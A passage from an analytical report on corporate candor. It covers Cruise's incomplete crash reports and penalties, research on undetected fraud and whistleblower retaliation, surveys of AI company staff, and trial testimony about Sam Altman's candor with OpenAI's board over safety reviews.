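NHTSA also required a written description of events before, during and after the crash. Cruise assigned it to a paralegal, who said he did not know about the dragging. His draft went to three people for approval, including the deputy general counsel who had called the movement the biggest issue. They made edits, such as changing "launching" to "deflecting" in the description of the Nissan hitting the woman, but nobody added the dragging. The second report, about a week later, left it out too. Cruise corrected the record on 3 November, after GM urged the company to be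 more complete.

In an earlier agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice, GM had admitted failing to tell NHTSA about a defective ignition switch, to which the company attributed 15 deaths.

### Intent, poor leadership or hostility to regulators

Quinn Emanuel found that the evidence did not establish that anyone at Cruise had intended to mislead regulators. Cruise had sent NHTSA the full video within hours and discussed the dragging openly with city officials. Quinn Emanuel mainly argued that Cruise would have been unlikely to do this if it were trying to hide the dragging from the DMV, because those agencies could pass the information on.

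The firm blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgment, weak coordination, an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators, and a failure to understand what a regulated company owes the government and the public. Nobody took charge of what Cruise would disclose, and senior executives missed important meetings. After the DMV suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October, Vogt wrote that he was struggling to understand why his staff had not volunteered the information.

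These explanations may overlap. Someone who sees a regulator as an enemy can decide to answer only the questions it asks and not think of this as deceit. But the firm's argument about the video explains less well what happened after the meetings. By then, Cruise employees knew that the connection had failed and that neither NHTSA nor the DMV had asked about the dragging. Some worried about this, but nobody contacted the DMV to explain.

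Koopman advises readers to assume that a law firm paid by Cruise would resolve ambiguities in the company's favor. He also points out that the firm did not interview regulators and spoke to few contractors. Still, the firm's report contains much of the evidence against Cruise, including the messages that show how many people knew.

### Penalties and the end of the taxi service

In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million under NHTSA's *Consent Order* for omitting from two reports that its car had dragged a pedestrian. After a review of its earlier reports, Cruise added details to four others, all about low-speed crashes without severe injuries. The order does not say why those details were missing.

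Two months later, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* announced that prosecutors had criminally charged Cruise with providing a false record with the intent to impede, obstruct or influence NHTSA's investigation. Cruise admitted the charge and agreed to pay $500,000. Under a deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors would not pursue the case if Cruise met the terms for three years.

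Cruise thus accepted responsibility for a charge that included the intent Quinn Emanuel had not found. The admission is important evidence, but no trial tested it, and the announcement did not name any employee who had the intent. Companies may also settle for reasons unrelated to their chances in court. In a separate settlement with the Public Utilities Commission, Cruise paid $112,500, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*.

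Vogt resigned, according to OPB's *GM's driverless car company Cruise is under investigation by several agencies* (2024), although Koopman describes him as sacked. Eleven employees involved in the briefings left, and Cruise cut 24 percent of its workforce. In December 2024, GM (2024) announced that it would stop funding Cruise's taxis and merge the company's technical staff with its own. GM had spent nearly $10 billion on Cruise since 2016, according to IoT World Today's *GM Stops Funding Cruise Self-Driving Taxis*. GM attributed the decision to the cost of expansion and growing competition, so the scandal may have contributed without being decisive.

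### How the three cases fit the five links

| Link | Enron | Theranos | Cruise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leader deceives in something small | Inferred; the record starts with false accounts in 1997 | Reported by Carreyrou, not tested in court | Not found; the first false statement was a mistake |
| Nobody corrects it | Documented | Reported by Carreyrou | Documented, for ten days with reporters and a month with NHTSA |
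| Others copy it, or it grows | Growth documented | Later fraud documented; a path from the 2008 forecasts inferred | Repeated omissions documented; copying of leaders inferred |
| Staff filter what they report | Inferred; several people objected | Two objectors' departures documented; wider silence inferred | Not found among engineers; contractors' knowledge did not reach leaders, for unclear reasons |
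| Decision-makers act without the information | Documented for the board, though the Senate subcommittee blamed it more | Documented for investors, not for Holmes | Documented for regulators, not for Cruise's leaders |

Investigators did not show that employees at any of these companies had stopped reporting problems because they saw a leader get away with a lie. More often, information about problems reached senior people, who kept it from directors, investors or regulators. To detect such concealment at an AI developer, outside evaluators would need to compare what executives knew with what they told the board and the government.

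### What failed companies cannot reveal

Investigators examined Enron, Theranos and Cruise in detail because something went badly wrong at each company. Companies whose leaders exaggerated and then succeeded rarely have to hand over their messages. When Steve Jobs introduced the iPhone in 2007, the prototype crashed so often that he had to follow a rehearsed sequence of tasks, and engineers had set it to show a full-strength signal whatever the reception. Apple fixed the phone before it went on sale, and the public knows about the staged demonstration mainly because an engineer later described it to the journalist Fred Vogelstein.

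Suppose that leaders at 600 of 1,000 young companies exaggerate early on, and that leaders at six of those 600 later commit serious fraud. Investigators who study those six companies will find early exaggeration in every case, even though only 1 percent of the companies whose leaders exaggerated went on to have a serious fraud. To learn whether exaggeration raises the risk, the investigators would also have to count frauds among the 400 companies whose leaders were honest at first.

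Luck also affects which failures are discovered. The DMV learned from another government agency, not from Cruise, that the Cruise car had moved again. If every connection had failed on 3 October, the omission might have gone unnoticed for much longer. Cruise corrected its four reports on minor crashes only after a serious crash led to scrutiny of its reporting. A competitor with similar gaps in its reporting but no serious crash might never have looked for them.

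With hindsight, investigators of Enron's collapse had good reason to reread every complaint about Fastow's partnerships as a missed warning. Some complaints at companies where the feared disaster never came would have sounded just as alarming, but investigators had no reason to collect them. Economists have tried to estimate how much fraud goes undetected, but their estimates do not provide the messages and meeting records that would show how it began. Enron, Theranos and Cruise all collapsed or closed their main business, so they are an uncertain guide to what should follow from the allegations about candor at OpenAI, which has kept growing.

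A fairer test would compare companies' conduct from before anyone knew how they would turn out. Waymo ran driverless taxis in San Francisco at the same time as Cruise, under the same regulators and some of the same public pressure. Researchers could check both companies' crash reports against the original videos, including reports of crashes that attracted no attention. They would then know whether Cruise was unusually secretive before October 2023 or left out the same kinds of detail as Waymo.

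## What large studies show about fraud and whistleblowing

Studies of hundreds of companies can partly avoid the bias of looking only at famous collapses. Most of these studies examine misleading accounts, because lawsuits, regulators and corrected financial statements leave a public record of them. Nobody keeps a comparable record of safety warnings that went missing.

### How misreporting starts

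In *Executive Overconfidence and the Slippery Slope to Financial Misreporting* (2011), Schrand and Zechman examined 49 companies that the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission had pursued over misstated accounts. About a quarter of the cases, including Enron, met the legal standard for intent. Schrand and Zechman concluded that in the other three quarters, the first misstatement reflected an optimistic bias that was not necessarily intentional.

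Optimism can lead to fraud when results fall short of an executive's forecast. Suppose a chief executive sincerely expects customers to pay nearly all their bills, so the company sets aside $5 million for those who don't, but the losses reach $20 million. The chief executive can admit the mistake or hide the missing $15 million in the next accounts. An overconfident executive may hide it, expecting next year's profits to cover the gap. If they don't, the case continues much as Fleming and Zyglidopoulos describe.

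Serious deception can therefore grow out of an honest mistake, as it did at Cruise. A board that looks only for people who are already lying could miss someone whose sincere optimism will later give them something to hide.

The SEC had already caught all 49 companies, so researchers can't use them to estimate how often optimism leads to fraud. Researchers also struggle to tell years later whether an executive was sincerely optimistic or lying, and an accused executive has a strong reason to claim sincerity.

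### Fraud in booms

Investor optimism may also affect fraud. Wang, Winton and Yu (2010), in *Corporate Fraud and Business Conditions*, studied U.S. companies that first sold shares to the public between 1995 and 2005 (Carlson School of Management, *The Relationship Between Corporate Fraud and Investor Optimism*). Companies were more likely to commit fraud when investors were optimistic about the industry's prospects, but less likely when investors were extremely optimistic.

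An earlier mathematical model, in *Booms, Busts, and Fraud* (Povel, Singh and Winton, 2007), can explain this pattern. In the model, investors decide whether to pay for a closer look at a company. In bad times they are wary even of companies that report good results. In better times they trust a good report, so a weak company can raise money by faking one. At the height of a boom they may fund weak companies as well, and Winton told the Carlson School that "if investors are really optimistic, there's no need to commit fraud."

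In the model, fraud peaks toward the end of a boom and is discovered in the bust. A lack of scandals during a boom is therefore weak evidence that fraud is rare.

Wang and colleagues found that short-term executive pay also contributed to fraud. An executive whose bonus depends on this year's share price can gain from a lie that will surface in three years.

Their study measured how investors felt about an industry, not how fast a company was hiring, so it does not test whether rapid hiring weakens a norm of candor. An AI developer that raises money easily may have little reason to deceive investors but still want to mislead customers or regulators.

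### Fraud that nobody detects

Economists who want to know how common fraud is face a simple problem:

share of companies committing fraud = share caught ÷ chance that a fraud is caught

Public records show what share of companies are caught committing fraud, but not how likely a fraudulent company is to be caught. In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) estimated that likelihood using the collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's audit firm.

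About one-fifth of large listed U.S. companies used Andersen as their auditor in 2001. After the Enron scandal, they all had to find new auditors, who were afraid of missing another fraud. Journalists also searched Andersen's clients for the next scandal, as did short sellers, who profit when a share price falls. Dyck and colleagues counted only frauds that began before the end of November 2001, when companies could not yet have anticipated this scrutiny and improved their behavior.

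They then assumed that Andersen's clients had been no more fraudulent than other companies, and that the extra scrutiny exposed all of their fraud. If so, the rate of fraud discovered among Andersen's clients is the true rate for all companies. Suppose investigators catch 9 in every 100 Andersen clients and 3 in every 100 other companies. The other companies must also have had 9 frauds per 100, so the chance of being caught in normal times was one in three.

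The actual estimates varied with the kind of misconduct:

| Kind of misconduct | Estimated share detected in normal times |
|---|---|
| Securities fraud exposed by auditors | 29% |
| Corrections to published accounts, excluding clerical errors | 34% |
| All alleged securities fraud | 47% |
| Cases that led to SEC accounting enforcement releases | 52% |

Dyck and colleagues estimate that only about 33 percent of corporate frauds are detected, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 24 to 45 percent. They also estimate that in an average year about 10 percent of large public companies commit securities fraud and about 41 percent misreport their accounts in ways that go beyond clerical errors.

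The first assumption holds up fairly well. On eight measures covering 1998 to 2000, Andersen's clients were no more likely to misreport than other companies. If the second assumption is wrong and some fraud escaped the extra scrutiny, the share of fraud that normally goes undetected is larger than the estimate.

But the method could also exaggerate hidden fraud. Nervous new auditors may have demanded corrections that an ordinary auditor would have considered unnecessary, and lawyers may have brought weaker cases against Andersen's former clients. The securities frauds were allegations that companies settled out of court, so no judge or jury decided whether anyone had meant to deceive. An earlier draft, *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2014), estimated that only a quarter of frauds come to light and that one large company in seven was committing fraud. The figures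 depend on the researchers' choices, but in both versions most fraud goes undetected.

### Who exposes fraud

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined how alleged frauds at large U.S. companies became public between 1996 and 2004. The researchers started with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits and removed small companies and weak cases, which left 216. For each case, they read about 800 news articles to find out who first brought the fraud to light.

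Employees exposed the fraud in 17 percent of the cases, industry regulators and the media in 13 percent each, auditors in 10 percent, and the SEC in 7 percent. For Enron, Dyck and colleagues credited the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal rather than Sherron Watkins, because the scandal was already emerging when her warning became public. Some employees may have secretly tipped off reporters, so their true share could be higher.

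Someone other than an employee seems to have exposed the fraud first in more than four-fifths of the cases, although some employees presumably knew about it. They may have kept quiet, or told a manager and gone no further when nothing happened.

Employees who exposed fraud often suffered for it. In 45 percent of the employee cases, the whistleblower stayed anonymous. Of those who gave their names, 82 percent said that the company had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their job. These percentages imply that the 82 percent figure covers only about 20 people, and it is based on their own accounts.

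Financial rewards appear to make people more likely to expose fraud. Under the False Claims Act, someone who reveals a fraud against the U.S. government can receive 15 to 30 percent of what the government recovers. Successful claimants in the sample collected $46.7 million on average. In healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills, employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds, compared with 14 percent in other industries. Dyck and colleagues found no sign that the job protections in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed after Enron, had made employees more likely to expose fraud.

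### Few reports can mean few problems or fear

About three-quarters of the people who received SEC whistleblower awards had first raised their concerns internally, according to *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies*, a 2025 campaign post by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a Berlin nonprofit that supports concerned AI staff. Many companies run hotlines (phone lines or websites) where employees can report misconduct, often anonymously.

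A company can't judge its honesty by counting the problems its employees report. Suppose one company has 20 problems and employees report half of them, while another has 100 and employees report a tenth. Both companies receive ten reports. If the second company's employees become more afraid and report only one problem in twenty, its total falls to five and it looks better than the first.

In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), Stubben and Welch analyzed nearly two million hotline reports from more than 1,000 listed U.S. companies. They found that companies whose employees used the hotline more had fewer lawsuits and paid smaller settlements. In *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018), they interpreted a large number of reports as a sign that managers were trying to deal with problems early.

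Companies with heavy hotline use may have had fewer lawsuits for other reasons. In an article for NAVEX Global (2018), the hotline provider that supplied the data, the researchers point out that companies with active hotlines also tended to be older and more profitable. Good management may lead to both more reports and fewer lawsuits. Most of the reports were about personnel matters, according to JD Supra's *Report on whistleblower reporting*, and someone who readily complains about a rude manager may still hesitate to challenge a product launch.

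The article for NAVEX Global adds that many executive teams aimed to receive no reports. They could easily achieve this by not telling employees about the hotline or making them uncomfortable using it.

A hotline may also not work. Soltes (2020), in *Paper Versus Practice*, tested this by submitting four reports of alleged misconduct to nearly 250 companies. He ran into obstacles such as disconnected phone lines and bouncing emails at one-fifth of them, according to ProMarket. Directors at such a company could see no reports and conclude that all was well. Soltes's method doesn't show whether a company with a working hotline would protect the caller.

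To tell whether staff are afraid to report problems or have none to report, a company needs to know what they have seen as well as what they have reported. An anonymous survey can ask about both.

### How often people report retaliation

The Ethics & Compliance Initiative (ECI, 2025), a nonprofit, reported on more than 2,800 U.S. employees surveyed in 2023 for its Global Business Ethics Survey. Of these, 46 percent (roughly 1,300 people) had observed misconduct. Of those, 64 percent (about 820) reported it, and 49 percent of those who reported it (about 400) believed they had suffered retaliation.

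The 49 percent figure is much lower than the 82 percent among whistleblowers who exposed large frauds. ECI's respondents had reported misconduct of all kinds, and many of their reports would never have reached a newspaper. Neither figure comes from an independent check of what happened to each person, so some people may have mistaken an unrelated setback for retaliation, and others may have suffered retaliation without realizing it.

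The share of employees who reported misconduct they had seen fell from 75 percent in 2017 to 71 percent in 2020 and 64 percent in 2023, even though perceived retaliation also fell between 2020 and 2023. This could mean that managers started treating people better and staff were slow to notice, or that employees learned to report only what was safe. ECI (2023) notes that in the past retaliation tended to rise along with reporting.

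ECI's data also offer limited evidence that leaders' conduct shapes what staff do. ECI's *2023 Global Business Ethics Survey Report* (2023) measures ethical culture by combining employees' opinions of top management, supervisors and coworkers. U.S. employees who considered the culture weak were four times as likely to feel pressure to compromise their standards. But the same people answered both sets of questions, and someone whose supervisor pressures them will probably think less of the company's leaders. The measure also combines opinions of leaders and coworkers, so the result does not establish that leaders' deception causes problems among staff.

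*Whistleblowing in Organizations* (Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran, 2005) combined earlier studies covering 26 samples and 18,781 people. Characteristics of the person, the workplace and the wrongdoing were more strongly related to whether people said they would blow the whistle than to whether they did. Retaliation seemed to depend mainly on the circumstances, such as how much support the whistleblower had, so choosing braver employees would do little to prevent it.

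To their surprise, Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran also found that people closer to a wrongdoer were more willing, in principle, to report them. If this holds in practice, a deceptive chief executive's closest colleagues might be a better source of warnings than distant staff. But Oelrich (2021), in *Intention without action*, describes a long-standing concern that answers to hypothetical questions, often put to students, don't predict what employees do, and says researchers have rarely tested whether they do.

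Whistleblowers can face much worse than losing their jobs. Beri and Baker (2026) collected past whistleblower cases to learn how a program for AI staff should work. Four of the whistleblowers (13 percent), three of them employees of private companies, had received death threats. Cases well known enough to study are probably more dramatic than most, so an ordinary employee who reports a concern likely faces a far lower risk.

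### Surveys of AI company staff

AIWI has surveyed employees of leading AI companies about speaking up. Its founder, Karl Koch, presented early results in *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. About half of the respondents had little confidence that they could judge how serious a risk was. None was confident that the government would understand a report or act on it, and more than 90 percent could not name an organization that supports whistleblowers.

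Koch said that 55 percent of respondents did not know about an internal whistleblowing policy that their company claimed to have. The vast majority had received no training on it. Even if leaders are honest, employees will not use a policy they don't know about.

These percentages are weak evidence about AI companies as a whole. AIWI distributed the survey mainly through its own network, where worried employees are probably overrepresented. It also campaigns for better whistleblower protection, so people who share that aim had more reason to take part. On the other hand, the most frightened employees may have avoided the survey. Koch also presented the results without saying how many people had answered, so "none" could mean none of ten or none of several hundred.

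One insider told AIWI that using official channels would probably bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination." If that is common, counting dismissals would miss most of the retaliation at AI companies. But AIWI selected the quotation, and the insider was describing what they expected to happen.

A newer survey that AIWI developed with Coventry University is open to staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It includes questions that only insiders should be able to answer, to screen out impostors. Every question is optional, even the one about the respondent's employer, and AIWI says it will not compare companies. This protects respondents but rules out the most useful test, comparing how freely people speak at companies whose leaders differ in candor.

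Staff have reason to be careful. Koch estimates that only a few thousand people worldwide can see the most serious problems, so someone's employer and job could be enough to identify them. Surveying them can also provoke their employers. AIWI told Transformer, for its article *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, that an AI company it did not name had sent it a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign for whistleblowing policies.

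Interviews give more detail but no better estimate of how common silence is. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) describes a study commissioned by the U.S. government in which some workers at leading AI companies expressed serious concerns about safety. AIWI has since published six accounts by named whistleblowers and 16 anonymous ones from AI and other large technology companies. People who raised a concern and got a good answer would have had little reason to contribute.

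### From accounting fraud to doubts about safety

An accountant fired for objecting to false figures can later point to the corrected ones to show how far off the originals were. But nobody may ever learn whether a safety tester's warning was right, so a manager who wants to punish her for it can claim to be responding to poor judgment.

Many safety doubts also involve no crime. Koch said at least one leading developer had no working monitoring for misuse for about three to four weeks after a major release. Even if this created a serious risk, it might not have broken any law. Fraud researchers find their cases through lawsuits and regulatory penalties, so they would not have counted it.

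Company policies can cover doubts of this kind even where the law does not. For *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), the Future of Life Institute asked AI companies whether their policies covered credible safety concerns about conduct that breaks no specific rule, and whether they protected people who report in good faith without being certain. Four companies said they protected such people. These are the companies' own answers, and the disconnected phone lines Soltes found show that a policy may not work in practice.

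Cash rewards for reporting fraud would be hard to adapt to safety warnings at AI companies. The False Claims Act gives whistleblowers a share of the money that the government recovers, but there is no money to recover when a warning prevents an accident. A government could pay a fixed reward instead, though it would have to decide which uncertain warnings deserved one.

Large listed companies also have many people watching them. Analysts, auditors and short sellers exposed a substantial share of the frauds that Dyck and colleagues studied. Fewer of these people watch a privately owned AI developer, and none specializes in finding missing test results. Safety omissions could therefore be even less likely than fraud to be discovered. However, the press follows AI companies closely, and nobody has estimated how often such omissions are discovered.

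Schrand and Zechman's findings about optimism may apply more readily to safety. An executive could sincerely promise that the next model's safeguards will be strong, then learn shortly before launch that they are not. The missing $15 million has to be accounted for somewhere in the books, but a safety promise is usually vaguer, and the executive may be able to keep it by deciding that weaker safeguards are strong enough.

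## Testimony about candor among OpenAI's leaders

Much of the public record about candor at OpenAI exists because Elon Musk sued the company and lawyers questioned several of its current and former leaders under oath.

Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later started a competitor, xAI, sued in 2024. He accused chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman of abandoning the charitable mission he had helped pay for. The case ended in May 2026 because he had sued too late. Before the verdict, WIRED's *Elon Musk Had ‘Hair-Raising’ Idea of Passing OpenAI On to His Kids* had described that outcome as increasingly likely. Neither the judge nor the jury decided whether Altman had been candid.

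Most of the witnesses had something at stake. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, now runs a competitor. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley lost their seats on OpenAI's board after voting to fire Altman, and Musk wanted the court to remove Altman from his job. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist, has also started another AI company. But when he testified in October 2025, he still had a financial interest in OpenAI and thought it was probably paying his legal fees. That gave him a reason to protect the company, which makes his criticism of Altman somewhat more credible.

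### The approval of GPT-4's features

A nonprofit board of directors oversaw OpenAI's commercial business and could fire the chief executive. McCauley testified that this structure depended on the company's leaders keeping the directors informed, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). A separate deployment safety board, which OpenAI ran jointly with its partner and investor Microsoft, reviewed models before release.

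The earliest of three disputes over safety reviews concerns GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released in late 2022. In a deposition (sworn testimony before trial), a lawyer asked McCauley whether the incidents that led the directors to fire Altman included his statement that the safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. "Yes, that was a factor," she replied, as quoted in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026).

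In the New Yorker investigation *Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?*, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz (2026) report that Altman gave the directors this assurance at a meeting in December 2022, and that Toner asked for the paperwork. She learned that the safety board had not approved the two most controversial features. One let users fine-tune the model (train it further for a particular task), and the other turned it into a personal assistant. If these were two of McCauley's three enhancements, the safety board had approved at most one of the three that Altman said it had.

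McCauley was agreeing with a lawyer's description of the meeting, not giving her own account. Altman may also have believed what he said, since a chief executive who hears that a review went well can easily assume that it covered everything. The information was available, because Toner found the mistake by asking for documents, but a director who took Altman's word would have gone on believing that the features had passed.

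### The release in India

McCauley also confirmed that Altman had failed to tell the directors about a test of GPT-4 in India that went ahead without the joint safety board's review. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that Microsoft had released the model there through its Bing search engine. She did not think this version was very dangerous, but she thought OpenAI needed to set strong precedents before its technology became more powerful, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.

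Farrow and Marantz report that McCauley heard about the release when an employee stopped her as she left the December 2022 meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had just spent hours briefing the directors without mentioning it. Farrow and Marantz describe the product as an early version of ChatGPT, while Campbell and McCauley spoke of GPT-4. Business Insider's *Sam Altman had a bad day in court* confuses the release with a dispute over GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI launched almost a year later.

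Microsoft made the release, and McCauley's answer does not establish what Altman knew about it on the day of the meeting. If he knew, he was not candid, even if everything he said was true, because the directors could not oversee a review process without hearing that someone had skipped it.

### The disputed exemption for GPT-4 Turbo

Murati is a direct witness to the third dispute. She testified that Altman told her OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the deployment safety board. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she said no. She had checked with Jason Kwon, then the general counsel, and found that his account and Altman's were "not the same thing." To be safe, she sent the model through the board's review anyway (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*).

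Sutskever included the episode in a memo to the directors. Farrow and Marantz, who reviewed the memo, quote Kwon's written reply to Murati: "ugh . . . confused where sam got that impression." An OpenAI representative told them the matter was "not a big deal."

Kwon's reply is the strongest document in the three disputes, because he wrote it at the time and had no obvious reason to make trouble for Altman. It is good evidence that the legal department had not given the exemption, but weaker evidence that Altman lied, since Kwon wrote of an "impression" and Altman could have misunderstood an earlier conversation.

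The Mendocino Voice reported that Steven Molo, Musk's lead lawyer, gave a harsher version at the trial, contending that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without any safety review. That claim conflicts with Murati's testimony. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified that no board could accept such conduct. But he was assuming that Molo's version was true, and Musk's lawyers were paying him $1,500 an hour as an expert.

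### Other complaints about what the directors knew

McCauley confirmed six incidents, three of which did not involve safety reviews. In one of those three, Altman did not tell the directors about ChatGPT before OpenAI released it in November 2022. Toner testified that she found out from screenshots on Twitter and was not surprised, because she was used to the board being poorly informed (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*). Shivon Zilis, another director at the time, said the entire board had "voiced extreme concern." Zilis now works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children.

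Another incident followed an October 2023 article in which Toner, a board member, criticized OpenAI. Altman wanted Toner off the board, and McCauley confirmed that he had falsely claimed McCauley did too. Sutskever thought the article was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director, and at one point he also supported removing Toner.

The last was a delay in adding an AI safety expert to the board. Toner testified that Altman stalled and generally proposed candidates with backgrounds in commercial startups. Preferring those candidates would have left the directors less able to judge what Altman told them about safety, though the preference itself is not dishonest.

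### How the complaints reached the directors

Murati made her first recorded complaints directly to Altman in September 2022, in a written list of criticisms. She said that constant panic created "chaos and churn" and that he should raise concerns with her himself (Field, 2026, *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*). She later passed screenshots and other material to Sutskever, who was a director as well as an executive.

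In 2023 Sutskever began talking to the three independent directors: Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, who runs Quora. According to a partial *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, one or all of them asked him for screenshots to support his claims. He put together a memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of weakening his executives and turning them against each other. He thought the directors should fire Altman.

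Sutskever took care to keep the memo secret. Farrow and Marantz report that it included pictures taken with a phone, apparently to avoid detection on company devices. He sent it in a form that would disappear because he feared a leak. He testified that he did not send it to Altman because Altman "would just find a way to make" the discussions with the directors "disappear."

Sutskever testified about a 52-page memo on Altman, while Farrow and Marantz describe about seventy pages of memos. The other 18 or so pages are probably a separate memo about Brockman, which Sutskever said he had also sent to the directors. The length of that memo did not come up in his testimony.

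Sutskever had been considering removing Altman for at least a year. Reuters reported from the trial that he had spent about a year gathering evidence. In his deposition he said that "planning" was the wrong word for most of that time, because removal had not seemed feasible. He was waiting until most directors were no longer "obviously friendly with Sam," which happened after several left the board in 2023.

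Much of the memo was secondhand. Sutskever wrote, for example, that the startup investor Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behavior. He had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive. Altman denies that Y Combinator fired him. Sutskever did not check the story with Lightcap or ask Kwon about the legal department's supposed exemption. He told OpenAI's lawyer that it had not occurred to him to speak to the people he named, because he "fully believed" Murati.

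He also testified that he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety board, or whether Altman had wanted it to. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge." When the lawyer asked whether new facts had changed his view, he said no.

In the earlier illustration with four handoffs, bad news could get lost on its way up. Sutskever's memo carried the opposite risk, because it gathered complaints in one document and directors could mistake several stories from Murati for accounts from several independent witnesses. Sutskever suggested other people for the directors to interview, but he did not know whether they had done so.

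### The firing and the employees' letter

On 16 November 2023 Toner, McCauley, D'Angelo and Sutskever signed a document firing Altman and making Murati interim chief executive. They announced the next day that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board," but gave no examples.

Employees therefore had to decide whom to believe without knowing about the safety reviews. McCauley testified that the directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning staff to say there had been "an evil coup." Sutskever recalled that executives warned the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman. He said Toner replied, in effect, that the company's destruction could be consistent with its mission.

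The directors fired Altman for a lack of candor, but they were not candid enough with employees to win their support. Farrow and Marantz report that the directors were following legal advice when they said so little. A fuller statement might also have exposed Murati and Sutskever as sources. Murati pressed the directors for a better justification, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). She testified that they had not followed a trustworthy process. Sutskever called the process rushed and blamed the directors' inexperience.

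Toner, in turn, criticized Murati for not telling her team that her conversations with the directors had contributed significantly to the firing. Toner said Murati had waited to see which way the wind would blow without realizing "that she was the wind."

Within days, more than 750 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft. Murati was the first to sign, and Sutskever signed too.

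Many employees also had a lot of money at stake. Thrive Capital, an investment firm, was about to lead a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion and let staff sell some of their shares. Farrow and Marantz report that Thrive paused its investment after the firing and suggested it would go ahead only if Altman returned. As Microsoft discussed hiring OpenAI's staff, Lightcap estimated paying them for their shares would cost $25 billion without Sutskever's vested stake and $29 billion with it, according to Heath. The lower figure averages more than $30 million per employee, although the shares were unevenly distributed.

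The letter is poor evidence that employees considered Altman candid. Farrow and Marantz write that some who hesitated to sign received pleading calls and messages from colleagues. Campbell testified that she signed because she thought the staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care less about safety.

Sutskever's conduct is hard to explain by money alone. He moved against Altman despite having about $4 billion in vested shares, perhaps more than any other individual, and testified that he was not worried about losing them. He withdrew his support for the firing because he believed OpenAI would otherwise be destroyed.

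Less than five days after the announcement, Altman was chief executive again. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats, while D'Angelo stayed. The new directors were Bret Taylor, a former technology chief at Facebook, and Lawrence Summers, a former president of Harvard.

### The WilmerHale review

The departing directors demanded an outside investigation as a condition of leaving, and the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to conduct it. In March 2024 OpenAI announced the firm's conclusion that the directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal."

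WilmerHale could have decided that Altman misled the directors and still concluded that they were free to keep him. The announcement included no finding on whether his statements about the safety reviews were true.

Citing the review, OpenAI later told Fortune (2024) that the firing "was not based on concerns regarding product safety or security." According to Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members*, Taylor and Summers wrote in The Economist that WilmerHale had rejected the idea that any AI safety concern made it necessary to replace Altman.

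This does not necessarily contradict McCauley, who confirmed that disputes over safety reviews contributed to the decision. A director could believe that every released model was safe and still not trust Altman's next assurance about a review. Toner had made a similar distinction in public. She denied that a technological advance had frightened the directors and blamed years of withheld information and "outright lying," according to Fortune (2024).

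Nobody outside a small group can check WilmerHale's reasoning. Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member* noted Toner and McCauley's complaint that OpenAI had not given the report to employees, the press or the public. Farrow and Marantz later reported that the lawyers had briefed Taylor and Summers orally instead of writing a report. Taylor told Farrow and Marantz that these briefings made a formal report unnecessary and that the review was "thorough and independent." At Cruise, by contrast, Quinn Emanuel's published report included messages that readers could compare with its conclusions.

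People close to the WilmerHale review disagree about how well it worked. One employee told Farrow and Marantz that investigators cared only about the immediate dispute, not Altman's longer history. Others were reluctant to share concerns because they thought the firm was doing too little to protect their anonymity. Some lawyers on the review replied that they had followed the facts wherever they led.

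While negotiating his return, Altman texted Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, to propose a board of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo, and said Taylor would handle the investigation. McCauley testified that she had worried about whether Taylor could be impartial, partly because he had known Altman for a long time. Altman told the jury that he had needed reassurance before coming back, and that the directors who had fired him appointed the new members. Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt Taylor's or Summers's independence.

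### Misunderstanding, conflict avoidance or deceit

Altman testified, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," according to Ortutay and O'Brien's *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (2026). He disputed that the directors had fired him for lying. He attributed the firing to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust, The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported. "I was not trying to deceive the board," he said, as quoted in ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

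When Molo asked Altman whether he always told the truth, Altman said he was sure there had been some time in his life when he had not. He denied lying to advance his business interests.

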